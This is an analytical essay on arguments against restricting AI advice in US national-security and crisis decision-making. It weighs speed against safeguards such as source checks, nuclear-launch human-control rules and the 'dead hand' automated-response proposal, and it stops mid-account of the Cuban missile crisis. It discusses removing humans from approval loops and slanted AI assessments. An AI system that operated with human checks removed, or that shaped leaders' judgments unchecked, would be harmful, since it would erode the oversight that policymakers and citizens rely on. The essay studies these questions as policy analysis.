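# Decision-advantage arguments against restricting AI in national-security decision-making

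## What decision advantage means and what limits on AI advice restrict

Decision-advantage arguments are objections to rules on artificial intelligence in national security. Governments have begun to use AI to advise military and foreign-policy decision-makers, and some lawmakers and scholars want to restrict that use. Opponents of restrictions, many of them in US commissions and defense circles, argue that a restricted government will decide more slowly than a rival such as China, or with worse information, and may lose a confrontation as a result. Whether they are right can depend on the rule, so it helps to consider a particular one.

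Suppose a president or Congress required that, in a strategic crisis (a confrontation between states in which political leaders decide and major war is possible), a person check the sources of every AI-written assessment before it reaches the president. An analyst would open each report the assessment cites, confirm that it exists and supports the claim, and sign off. This would catch invented or misread evidence. It would do less about the danger, raised by Yarhi-Milo (2026) in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, that AI will hand leaders back their own assumptions "with the authority of objective analysis", because a slanted assessment can cite only genuine sources. The decision-advantage objection starts with the time the check takes.

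Such a rule would already apply to at least one CIA report. In April 2026 Michael Ellis, the agency's deputy director, disclosed that it had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). That article does not specify how much people shaped the report. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no human took part in the writing.

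### Decision advantage: speed and quality, absolute and relative

Decision advantage means being able to decide faster or better than a rival, by enough to change the outcome. A staff that finishes its plan an hour before the enemy's staff gains no decision advantage if neither side can move its ships for several days.

Official usage is looser. The Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023) describes decision advantage as "a competitive condition" with five outcomes, ranging from battlefield awareness to efficient business operations. Under this definition, a faster supply office counts as evidence for decision advantage, though we can learn little from it about a president's choices in a crisis.

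The same strategy promises "better decisions faster", which combines quality and speed. Speed here means how soon an order follows news of an event, and quality means how well the choice fits the facts and the decider's aims. The source check gives up some speed to try to improve quality. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on how fast the situation is changing, as Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) point out in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1*. A decision based on a single assessment may be out of date by the time anyone carries it out, but a staff that keeps refining its assessment may miss the chance to act.

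The term can also mean deciding better than before (the absolute sense) or deciding better than a rival (the relative sense), and writers switch between the two. *Decision Advantage and Initiative* (Price 2024) collects definitions of both kinds. Air Force doctrine from 2021 leans toward the absolute sense. It treats decision advantage as the product of understanding the situation, sharing information, and making and communicating decisions, though it adds that this requires keeping an advantage in every domain. The Army's version is explicitly relative. General John Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, described "decision dominance" as the ability to go from sensing to acting "faster and more effectively than any adversary". The intelligence writers John MacGaffin and Peter Oleson fall in between, since they say the advantage lies in being better informed and matters most when the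 adversary lacks the same insight.

Suppose an American staff needs ten hours to settle on a response and its Chinese counterpart needs eight. AI tools cut the American time to six hours, making the Americans four hours faster than before and two hours faster than the Chinese. Then the Chinese staff adopts similar tools and cuts its time to four hours. The Americans still have the four hours they saved, which they can use for thinking or diplomacy, but they are again two hours behind. Evidence that AI makes a staff faster than it used to be shows only an absolute advantage, so it can't by itself establish that limits give China an edge, which is a claim about relative advantage.

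Because decision advantage is relative, a side can also increase it without improving its own decisions. Price notes that Army doctrine seeks it chiefly by confusing the enemy's decision-makers. He also cautions that a decision gives no advantage until someone acts on it and forces the other side to respond.

### Boyd's OODA loop

Much of this thinking goes back to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who flew F-86 fighters in the Korean War. Boyd described conflict as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known as the OODA loop. A pilot sees the other aircraft, works out what it is doing, picks a maneuver and flies it. If he finishes before his opponent has gone through the same steps, the opponent has to start over. *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (Raska, 2025) traces how Boyd then spent two decades extending the idea from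 dogfights to whole campaigns. Boyd put the most weight on orientation, the step at which people use their culture, training and experience to make sense of what they have observed. In a 1987 briefing that Price quotes, he called it the *schwerpunkt*, or center of gravity. The popular version of the loop keeps only the speed, and holds that the faster side wins. Boyd aimed to bewilder the enemy, which takes more than speed, and a staff that quickly misreads a situation only takes the wrong action sooner. Frans Osinga, a longtime student of Boyd's work, lists the emphasis on speed as the first misconception about the loop.

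### What AI advice consists of

AI advice means the summaries, forecasts, assessments or recommended options that an AI system gives to human decision-makers. It includes a list of suggested targets on an officer's screen but not a weapon that selects and strikes a target on its own, which raises different questions.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates military decision-support systems to the 1970s, when engineers built them from elaborate hand-made decision trees. Developers now train them on data instead. In Boyd's loop, these systems help with observing and orienting by sorting raw intelligence and assembling a picture of the situation, and with deciding by generating and ranking options. AI advice therefore affects orientation, the step Boyd thought mattered most. Raska worries that handing orientation to opaque systems trained on past data will speed up sense-making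 but add a new layer of confusion, which he calls a "digital fog of war".

The form of the advice depends on who receives it. In an air operations center, the headquarters that plans and directs air missions, the advice is frequent and fairly narrow. Software identifies vehicles in satellite images, combines radar tracks and ranks courses of action, the plans from which a commander chooses. Wood and colleagues describe a commercial product, Palantir's MetaConstellation, that alerts users when events match a trigger they have set and accepts questions in plain English. Price expects software to take over much of the work on decision-support matrices. These are charts in which staff set out in advance what they must know before each foreseeable decision and the risks of each choice.

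Intelligence agencies produce written assessments. Ellis said that AI "coworkers" will help CIA analysts draft key judgments (the main conclusions of an assessment), edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's standards of analysis. He also said that the tools will not do the analysts' thinking for them. That is hard to reconcile with using them to help draft key judgments, since whoever drafts those has already done much of the orienting.

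AI could also contribute advice in the National Security Council, where the US president meets senior advisers. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, explored this by giving a group of technology and regional experts a fictional Chinese blockade of Taiwan and a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain their likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know more about the system and why it recommended what it did. Chivvis and Kavanagh also think such an assistant could be useful for criticizing the favored plan or raising an option nobody has mentioned. But one participant compared it to having Henry Kissinger at the table, and people may not always challenge an adviser of that stature.

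### Four kinds of limit

A limit is a rule that bars, narrows or sets conditions on the use of AI advice in a decision. In US practice, limits take the form of bans or conditions on particular uses, rules about which models agencies may buy, and usage terms that suppliers set.

Bans get the most attention, but they often restrict advice the least. *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), from Senator Slotkin's office, proposed to prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons, but a president could still ask an AI system whether to launch. Another bill, the HALO Act, comes closer to restricting advice. Its text, as quoted in The Debrief's *We Must Act Now*, would forbid removing a human from actions critical to "informing and executing decisions by the President". AI could still contribute to the president's briefing as long as a person remained involved. The Institute for Law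 & AI has published a proposal that falls between a ban and a condition. Congress would prohibit specified kinds of AI by default in certain areas of government, and the president would need congressional approval for each deployment.

The source check is a condition, a rule that permits AI advice once it has passed a safeguard such as a test, a source check or a second approval. The Biden White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) set a similar condition when it prohibited agencies from circulating analysis based solely on AI outputs without a clear warning to the reader. The framework listed this rule among its bans, but it worked as a condition because a warning was enough to satisfy it. Agencies that used AI as the sole means of producing finished intelligence also had to test the system in realistic settings and guard against automation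 bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An agency's chief AI officer could waive these practices for up to a year at a time, on a written finding that they created an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, set further conditions in *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It required agencies to tell recipients, for instance with a watermark, when AI had produced or "substantially influenced" what they received, unless security or operational reasons prevented it. Agencies also had to let staff challenge and reject AI findings. Federal News Network reported that intelligence officers also have standards for citing AI-generated reporting, which a source checker could use. The 2024 framework is no longer in force, because President Trump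 rescinded the Biden memorandum behind it and the associated guidance in June 2026. He did so in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also ordered officials to write new policy.

The wording of a condition determines what it covers. If a CIA analyst edits key judgments that an AI system drafted, the result no longer rests "solely" on AI outputs, and the 2024 warning requirement would not have applied. ODNI's "substantially influenced" would probably cover it. "AI-written", the term in the source-check rule, might or might not. Wood and colleagues argue that rule-makers should avoid the word "AI" as far as they can and name the type of system they mean. That advice applies here, since few people would want a president's briefing delayed because software had translated one of the intercepted calls it drew on.

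Purchasing rules take effect before rules on use, because an analyst cannot consult a model that the agency may not buy. In the 2026 memorandum, the White House told agencies to bring in advanced models from several vendors quickly and to require that systems be reliable and controllable. It also told them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy. A purchasing rule can narrow AI advice even if nobody intended it to. Earlier in 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the products of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a "supply chain risk", and President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase them out; the company challenged the move in court, Defense One reported.

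That dispute began over a supplier's contract terms. Nguyen and Horowitz recount in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* that the Pentagon demanded use for "all lawful purposes" and Anthropic refused to drop its contractual limits on lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Neither limit would have stopped a commander from asking the model for a summary or a plan. But a supplier could write a term that did, and officials dislike the idea of a company having that power in wartime. The 2026 memorandum therefore also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system in use without the government's knowledge and approval. Nguyen observes that this settles who controls the deployed system but not who decides what it may lawfully do.

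### Crisis stability and the security dilemma

Defenders of limits usually appeal to two older ideas from the study of war. The first is crisis stability, the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking or escalating first. The second comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who explained how leaders gain bargaining power by letting the risk of uncontrolled escalation rise, and how doing so can lead to a war they did not intend. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online defense journal, uses his work to analyze AI in nuclear crises.

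Let P be the value a leader places on the crisis ending peacefully, F the value of striking first and S the value of being struck first, with P the best and S the worst. If the leader thinks the enemy will attack with probability p, waiting is worth (1 − p)P + pS on average, so striking first looks better once p exceeds (P − F)/(P − S). With P at 0, F at −60 and S at −100, that threshold is 0.6. If better planning tools reduce the leader's expected losses from a first strike, so that F rises to −30, the threshold falls to 0.3, and a leader who puts p between 0.3 and 0.6 would now attack instead of waiting. AI advice can change either p or F, since an alarming assessment raises p and a better war plan raises F.

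In a security dilemma, one state's steps to protect itself make another less secure and prompt it to respond. This happens over years, as states arm and reorganize. Suppose the United States speeds up its warning and planning because it fears a surprise attack. Chinese planners cannot tell whether the same tools would also speed up an American attack, so they shorten their own procedures. Both governments may then have less time to think and be no safer than before.

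### Questions for judging a limit

Anyone judging the source-check rule, or any other limit, needs to answer the following questions in order, because an early answer can settle the case. If a few hours' delay would change nothing, for example, the objection about speed fails whatever tools China has.

1. What exactly do opponents of the limit claim, and which premises does the claim need?
2. Does this decision reward speed? How long is the decision window, the time between learning of an event and the last moment at which a response is still useful?
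3. How much speed or insight does AI advice add to what the staff could do without it?
4. How much time does the safeguard take, and does that fit inside the window?
5. What advantage remains once the rival uses AI advice too?
6. Would unrestricted AI advice make either side readier to strike or escalate first?
7. Can the limit last if the rival adopts nothing similar?
8. If the limit depends on the rival's restraint, can anyone verify what happens inside the rival's government?
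9. Can allies who share intelligence and plans work with a partner bound by the limit?

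## The argument against limits, stated premise by premise

The argument against limits grew out of a broader case for adopting AI. The best-known statement of that case is the *Final Report* (2021) of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a bipartisan group of 15 technologists, executives, academics and security professionals chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt. The report warns that a country invites disaster if it tries to defend itself without AI against adversaries who use AI to act at machine speed. On its own, the warning could apply to any decision, including a president's.

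### What the 2021 commission warned about

In their next, narrower sentence, the commissioners list cyberattacks, disinformation, drone swarms and missiles as the threats that human operators could not keep up with without help from machines. These attacks come too fast, or in too great a number, for people to handle one at a time, so responding to them is unlike a cabinet discussing how to answer a blockade.

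The commissioners said little about that kind of deliberation. NSCAI's *AI and Warfare*, the chapter on military operations, mentions strategic decision-making only in passing, in a list that also includes back-office support. They developed the example of targeting, in which information passes from a sensor through a series of people to a weapon, and AI could automate some of the steps in between. Even there, they expected most AI tools to complement people, and they wanted command to stay centered on humans "for the foreseeable future".

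They came closer to AI advice when they discussed intelligence, the national-security mission they expected to benefit most from AI. They wanted agencies to use AI to "augment human judgment". This is relevant to a CIA assessment, but the gain they expected was better insight from collection and analysis. The warning about machine speed does not apply to an assessment that a president will read the next morning.

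The commissioners themselves asked for a limit on AI in nuclear decisions. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* recommends that the United States publicly affirm that only humans may authorize nuclear use, and that it press Russia and China to do the same. The commissioners thought an American statement could calm rivals who feared a surprise attack run by AI. In a footnote, they accepted AI in early warning, where it could detect launches and combine data from several sensors to weed out false alarms. Although this limit would still let AI inform a president's decision, it shows that the commission did not think all limits were dangerous.

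### From adopting AI to removing limits

An argument for using AI does not by itself justify opposing limits on it. For example, a White House staff that had to check the sources of AI-written assessments would still be using AI. Later US documents added the missing premise, to different degrees, by treating some safeguards as obstacles.

The Department of Defense's 2023 adoption strategy made a mild version of the argument against limits. "We cannot afford to wait", the department wrote, because China and other competitors had "widely communicated their intentions to field AI for military advantage". One of the strategy's goals paired stronger governance with the removal of policy barriers, particularly those that "unnecessarily" impede research, planning and intelligence sharing. Officials also drew the department's needs as a pyramid, with good data at the base and "Responsible AI", its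 principles for designing and using these systems, at the top. They wrote that sound data and testing help to produce decision advantage.

The tone changed on January 9, 2026, when the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, issued its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Department of War, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He told senior leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth did not define alignment, which in AI research usually means how closely a system's behavior matches what its developers and users intend.

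He also listed "blockers" he wanted removed, including rules on data sharing, security authorizations, testing and certification. A new "Barrier Removal Board" would meet monthly and could waive any requirement that did not come from a statute. He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release, and models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, said, "Speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

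In June 2026 the White House turned this into a comparison with rivals. Section 1 of NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum that replaced the Biden-era rules, cites "undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption" while competitors went on deploying AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". This implies that American restraint slowed adoption without leading rivals to show restraint themselves. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum as a decisive shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption.

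The shift is real but easy to exaggerate. Section 2 of the memorandum still requires rigorous testing and holds commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use. The previous administration also had a sense of urgency. When Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced the rules that President Trump later rescinded, he put "sheer speed" first among the things that set AI apart from earlier technologies (Sullivan, 2024, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*).

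### The five premises

None of these texts sets out the whole argument in order. In its strongest form, it has five premises:

1. Speed and insight decide the outcome of confrontations between states.
2. AI advice gives decision-makers speed and insight that they would otherwise lack.
3. Limits on AI advice take away a substantial part of that gain.
4. Rivals such as China will not limit themselves to a comparable degree.
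5. What a state loses by limiting itself outweighs the risks that the limits reduce.

The conclusion is that the United States should reject such limits. If speed and insight matter, AI supplies them, limits remove them and rivals keep theirs, then a limit leaves the United States in a worse position than it would be without one. That alone does not justify rejecting the limit, since a government might sensibly accept a worse position in exchange for a smaller chance of a catastrophic mistake. The conclusion therefore also depends on the premise that the loss outweighs the risk.

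Stated this way, the argument requires less than its slogans suggest. It can hold even if speed does not win every confrontation and China has some rules, as long as those rules hinder China less. If China adopted identical limits, part of the argument would survive, because both countries would decide more slowly or with less insight than they could without the limits. But the claim that limits give China an advantage would then be false.

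Defenders can also explain why they would act before the evidence is in. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, which opens the 2021 report, Schmidt and Work borrow Henry Kissinger's dilemma that leaders have the most room to act when they know the least, and have often lost that room by the time they know more. A government that waits for proof that AI advice wins confrontations may get that proof by losing one. This is a fair point, but it supports limits just as well, because safeguards are easier to introduce before agencies depend on a tool, which is also when officials know least about what the tool will get wrong.

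### A strong version and a modest one

The same five premises can support two different conclusions. The strong conclusion is that any limit on AI advice harms national security. A more modest one is that limits have a downside, which anyone proposing a limit must take into account.

Let q be the probability that a limit worsens the outcome by delaying a decision or removing an insight, and let L be the size of that loss. Let r be the probability that the limit prevents a serious error, and H the harm the error would have done. The limit is worth having if rH is greater than qL. The modest version of the argument is only that qL is above zero and belongs in the calculation. The strong version makes the much stronger claim that qL is greater than rH for every limit and every decision.

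Suppose the source check is applied during a blockade that will last for weeks. The delay has a 1% chance of losing the United States something worth 100 units, and the check has a 5% chance of catching an error that would lose 60. The expected loss is 1 and the expected benefit is 3, so the check is worthwhile. If a ship's crew had to make a similar check as missiles approached, and the delay were 90% likely to lose the ship, also worth 100, the expected loss would be 90 and no plausible benefit would make up for it. These numbers are invented, but the strong version of the argument fails if even one real decision resembles the blockade case. The modest version is compatible with both cases.

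Hegseth's memorandum comes closest to the strong version, because it ranks the risk of slowness above the risk of misalignment without distinguishing between kinds of decisions. But he left statutory requirements in place and asked for freedom only within the law. Most other writers make a more modest argument. In *AI for Military Decision-Making*, Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) see why commanders want these systems, especially at the operational level of war, where staffs must combine a lot of information quickly, but add that enthusiasm has to be balanced with an understanding of what the systems can and cannot do. A 2026 National Defense University essay, INSS's *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare Part 2*, presents properly governed AI as a way to keep a command's understanding up to date, and calls the human roles of judgment and accountable command "indispensable".

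People debating limits may conflate the two versions of the argument. For example, someone may correctly show that a limit would be ruinous in missile defense, which supports the modest version, and then use that result to argue against a limit on presidential briefings.

### Evidence that speed and insight decide outcomes

This premise is best supported when an attack is already under way, since a missile's flight time sets a deadline that nobody can extend. Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026), a paper from a company that sells AI planning and alerting systems to the US military, gives a historical example. During the Battle of Britain, women in an underground "filter room" combined reports from radar operators into a single picture of the incoming German bombers. Headquarters used it to send up fighters, which had little fuel and so had to leave at the right moment in the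 right direction. Britain's advantage came from both speed and insight, and it had no AI.

The case is still about air defense, but the company's writers extend its lesson to every level of command, from "strategic signaling down to tactical movements", and say that "speed to decision is a weapons system of its own". Their example from Ukraine does not support this. They credit Ukraine with fielding new technology faster than Russia could develop countermeasures, which concerns how quickly an army equips itself. A government that does this very well can still be slow to decide how to answer an ultimatum.

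Other writers simply assert the premise. In *AI can't wait*, Horacio Rozanski (2025), chairman and chief executive of the large defense contractor Booz Allen, writes that "a split second of decision advantage" can separate victory from defeat for a battlefield commander. He also lists strategic decision-making among the areas in which AI already helps, but gives no example of a leader who lost a crisis because a decision came a split second too late.

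Annett (2026), writing from the National Defense University, also offers no data in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*. Annett expects differences in decision-making ability and speed to prove "decisive", and thinks that fast AI-enabled action brings more advantage than slow-moving international norms. But Annett would vary human control with the decision, and favors keeping a human in the loop for "commitment-sensitive decisions" to preserve legal clarity and control over escalation. A president's choice in a strategic crisis surely belongs in that group. Annett also wants legal and policy constraints built into the systems from the start, because reviews added later by outsiders tend to work less well. So a writer who considers speed decisive can still favor limits, and disagree mainly about where to put them.

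The commission's examples do not include the president's own decisions. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, consider the president's response to a nuclear attack. They write that Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive in the 1950s, but land-based missiles cut the warning to about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. They also quote a RAND engineer who estimates that a hypersonic cruise missile would take perhaps six minutes from launch to impact, though rivals were still developing such weapons at the time. Detecting an attack and transmitting orders use up part of that time. This is real evidence that one presidential decision can have a very short window, but it does not apply to crises that unfold over days.

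Lowther and McGiffin proposed that the United States consider an AI system that would go far beyond giving advice by detecting an attack and ordering a response from options the president had approved in advance. Their article drew mostly critical responses, including *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019), which opposed reviving the idea. A few weeks later, Lowther (2019) protested in a follow-up, *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, that the article's argument had been far more nuanced than its title.

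### Evidence that AI supplies the advantage and limits remove it

Lowther and McGiffin also made a concession that opponents of limits rarely repeat. They were writing about the case in which speed matters most, yet they thought that using AI to help detect an attack and match it with a planned response would relieve the time pressure only "to a small degree". If a president has six minutes to decide, faster analysis does not extend that deadline.

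The evidence is better for battlefield choices. The commissioners cited a September 2020 test by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. According to The Cipher Brief's *A New Warfighting Paradigm*, the test involved an Air Force software tool meant to help a mission commander quickly find and choose among options, drawn from several military services, for hitting incoming targets. This counts as AI advice, though on a narrow choice made under fire. The 2023 strategy mentions benefits the Pentagon had already observed but gives no measurements. Scale AI's writers contrast their planning software with staff work that takes months and produces "binders of static options", but they describe a system still in development. Researchers have since tested AI planning tools more directly.

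The claim that limits remove the advantage has the least support of any premise. In NSPM-11, the White House blames bureaucracy without naming a rule or saying how long any delay lasts. Hegseth is more specific, but most of the blockers he lists, such as contracting, hiring and security authorizations, delay the delivery of a system. By "speed wins" he mainly means fast adoption. He ordered officials to measure "deployment velocity" and called cycle time and adoption rates the decisive variables.

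Adopting AI quickly is different from deciding quickly. Waiving a certification test might bring a new model to a headquarters three months sooner, but it will not make the staff plan any faster once they have the model. The source check doesn't delay procurement, but it adds time to each assessment. Adoption and decision-making are connected, because a staff that gets its model early is better equipped if a crisis breaks out during those three months. But evidence that slow procurement is harmful doesn't establish that checking an assessment is harmful.

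Scale AI's paper describes people "in the loop", who must approve each action, as "bottlenecking and stalling action", and proposes moving commanders "on the loop", where they supervise and step in when needed. It does not report how long an approval takes. NSCAI warned that requiring a human to authorize every step of an attack might backfire, because commanders might turn to unguided weapons, which are less precise and could kill more civilians. Something similar could happen with advice. An official in a hurry might avoid the source check by writing the president a memo without AI, and the memo might be worse than the assessment it replaced.

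However, the commissioners saw that safeguards can increase the use of AI. They wrote that if systems behave unpredictably, leaders will not adopt them and operators will not use them. Scale AI agrees, even though it has products to sell. It says that commanders must not hand authority to a "black box" and calls testing a "strategic imperative". A president who knows that someone has checked the sources may act on an assessment at once instead of asking for a second opinion. The check could then save time overall, so any delay has to be measured across the whole decision.

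### Evidence that rivals will not limit themselves

The commission gave the most detailed evidence on this point. Russia had sent poorly performing unmanned ground vehicles into combat in Syria. The Chinese manufacturer Ziyan advertised its Blowfish A3 drone as able to carry out lethal strikes autonomously, and China was exporting armed drones of this kind. Neither government had published anything like the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons.

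All of this evidence is about weapons and dates from 2021 or earlier, so we can learn little from it about whether Chinese leaders let AI systems summarize intelligence for them, or what checks their staffs apply. The commissioners also acknowledged that Russian and Chinese procedures are secret, "if they exist at all". Outsiders therefore cannot conclude from the lack of published rules that Russia and China have none.

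Later writers offered less evidence. Rozanski writes that China's developers face "far less governance" and that America's adversaries are "playing by different rules", but identifies none of those rules. The White House cites no source for its statement about human oversight either. Section 4 of the same memorandum orders the director of national intelligence to prioritize collecting and analyzing information on foreign AI, including rivals' uses of it and their "AI governance and policies". Officials may already have had classified evidence, but the public has only the assertion, which now has to be considered alongside Lawder and Chiacu's (2026) report, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

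Even if China does use AI advice with fewer checks, it would not follow that China decides better. The Russian vehicles in Syria are an example of haste producing bad equipment. The commissioners drew a different lesson from rivals' carelessness than the White House did. They worried that badly tested systems would fail or misread signals and start an escalation that nobody wanted, which is a reason to fear careless rivals rather than copy them.

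### Weighing the loss against the risk

Hegseth wrote that leaders "must accept" that slowness is the greater risk, but he gave this as an instruction and compared no cases to support it. He also told officials to approach risk tradeoffs "as if we were at war", which largely decides in advance that speed should win, since war makes almost any delay more harmful. In a strategic crisis, leaders are usually trying to avoid war. An official who reasons as though it had already begun will put too little value on time for diplomacy or second thoughts.

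The commission did not accept a general ranking of this kind. It regarded speed as necessary against a drone swarm, but it wanted humans to keep authority over nuclear use however little time they had. It also saw speed as a hazard between governments, because it expected AI to quicken the pace of warfare and so reduce "the time and space available for de-escalatory measures".

The published evidence does not settle how to weigh the two risks, so much depends on the judgment of whoever weighs them, and some of the most confident writers would gain from faster adoption. Scale AI and Booz Allen are the obvious cases. The connection is less visible in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a report on AI agents in military staffs by Jensen and Matthew Strohmeyer for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The Pentagon's AI office funded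 the report, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* goes further and accuses technology companies of exploiting fear of China to escape safety checks. An author's financial interest is a good reason to ask for measurements, but it does not make the argument wrong, and people who build these systems know things about them that outsiders don't.

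Lowther and McGiffin were criticized, but they did compare their AI system with three alternatives: forces that could absorb a first strike and still retaliate, a policy of striking first on warning, and new deployments that would give adversaries equally little time and so push them to negotiate. They found serious drawbacks in all four options and said their main concern was not which one the United States chose. They gave no numbers, but they did weigh the risks of using AI against the risks of the alternatives. For the source check, the same exercise would compare a fully checked assessment that arrives late, an unchecked one that arrives on time, and one given a shorter check that covers only the claims on which the president's choice depends.

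## Which decisions reward speed

Opponents of limits say that speed and insight decide confrontations between states. This is true of some decisions but not others, depending on how much time there is to decide, whether acting first changes the outcome, and whether anyone can undo the act.

These features affect the expected harm a limit prevents, rH, and the expected loss it causes, qL. The window mostly determines q, the chance that the limit makes the outcome worse. A source check that takes two hours will almost certainly come too late if the window is ten minutes, but the delay will rarely matter if the window is a week. The advantage of acting first determines L, because a late decision loses little if the same options are still open the next day. Reversibility affects H, because a mistake does less harm if it can be undone. A navy can't recall a torpedo, but it can recall a ship it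 sent toward a disputed island an hour earlier if the intelligence proves wrong.

### Air battles and missile defense

An air battle manager follows radar tracks and tells pilots which aircraft to intercept. The manager can redirect a fighter later but can't recall a missile it has fired. Two fighters heading straight at each other, each flying at 300 meters per second, close 36 kilometers in a minute, so an instruction that arrives a minute late may concern an engagement that is already over. The side that fires first may also destroy the other before it can fire back. Software that ranks the possible intercepts is therefore useful even if it saves only seconds, and having an analyst check its sources first would take too long.

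Boyd designed the OODA loop for roughly the situation of a pilot in a one-on-one fight. Daniels (2021) points out in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* that such a pilot has few inputs to consider and faces an opponent in much the same position. Daniels thinks that even this pilot can cycle through the loop too fast, because a pilot who loses track of what the opponent is doing may gain less than one who waits for the moment of greatest advantage.

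In missile defense, the time to decide starts when the defenders detect the missile, so it can be much shorter than the flight. Lowther and McGiffin describe cruise missiles that hide behind terrain and arrive together from several directions, and glide vehicles that can conceal their target until the last few seconds. A crew that waits to be certain may run out of time to fire. Firing at a false track usually wastes only an interceptor, but if the track is an airliner, the mistake could kill everyone aboard. Officials therefore have to do most of the checking before an attack, when they can test the software and decide which tracks a crew may engage. Limits set in advance don't delay the crew during the attack.

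New weapons don't always shorten the time leaders have for a decision. O'Brien notes that over a long path a glide vehicle is slower than a traditional intercontinental missile, which gives leaders more warning but less information about where the weapon will land.

### A warning of nuclear attack

A president who learns that nuclear missiles may be on their way has only minutes to decide how to respond. That favors speed, but the decision also calls for caution because none is harder to undo.

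Lowther and McGiffin make the best case for speed here because, unlike most who argue for it, they identify a real deadline and explain why missing it would matter. They argue that deterrence depends on an adversary believing that the United States will detect an attack, decide on a response and transmit the order before it loses the ability to do so. If the warning time becomes shorter than those steps take, an adversary may start to think it could escape retaliation. They proposed an automated response to prevent this, and they cite a Soviet precedent called Perimeter, which could launch the remaining arsenal once the leadership had activated it.

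The deadline matters less if the United States doesn't have to launch before the warheads land. O'Brien observes that some American missile submarines are always at sea, so a strike on Washington would not destroy them. Rather than use a faster machine, he would give the president more time, with measures such as mobile command posts, restoring mid-air refueling to the presidential aircraft, and giving submarine captains sealed instructions to follow if the government is gone. Lowther and McGiffin considered a similar remedy, moving land-based missiles onto roads and railways so that more would survive. They objected that the country would have to absorb the first strike, with many deaths and possibly the loss of its leaders.

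Critics of automation disagree about how much the decision window has shrunk. O'Brien thinks the new Russian weapons have changed little, since submarines could already fire cruise missiles at Washington during the Cold War. *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, a Reader Supported News article also critical of automation, says that Lowther and McGiffin "are right about the decision window". Critics can agree with them about the window and still reject their solution, because its length depends partly on which forces a country builds.

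*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) says that a president may have only minutes to decide if the plan is to launch on warning, but days or weeks in other scenarios. Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, thinks the dangers of greatly accelerating these decisions probably outweigh the benefits. He is also concerned about AI that shapes a leader's picture of events well before any warning arrives. He wants governments to study this influence in advance, because there may be no time to examine it in a crisis, and staffs to disclose any generative AI behind assessments that support nuclear planning. There would be no time for a source check in the last six minutes before impact, but it could cover the previous week's intelligence reports, which will affect how the president interprets the warning.

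### The Cuban missile crisis

Records of the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962 show both what the US government wanted to do on the first day and what it chose after several days of argument.

On the morning of October 16, McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told President Kennedy that U-2 spy planes had photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy met his advisers three hours later, and the JFK Library has published a transcript. Secretary of State Dean Rusk offered two courses: a quick air strike, or a slower political campaign that would bring in allies and warn the Cuban and Soviet leaders. Most of the discussion was about the strike. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara insisted that any strike come before the missiles were operational, because the Soviets might launch those that survived. Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon thought a quick strike less likely to provoke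 Moscow than a slow build-up. The advisers mentioned a naval blockade mainly as an addition to the bombing, to keep more missiles from arriving. Near the end Kennedy said, "we're going to take out these, uh, missiles", though he had not decided how large the attack should be.

There was a good argument for a fast decision on October 16. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had just heard that an all-out effort could make the missiles operational within 24 hours, according to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meeting, October 16*.

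By October 20, McNamara's deadline had passed. According to the JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council*, intelligence officers reported sixteen operational missiles, which the Soviets could fire about eighteen hours after deciding to. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued that this was the last chance to destroy them, because the Soviets would soon camouflage them and any later use of force would bring much heavier losses. Kennedy agreed that the threat was growing every day.

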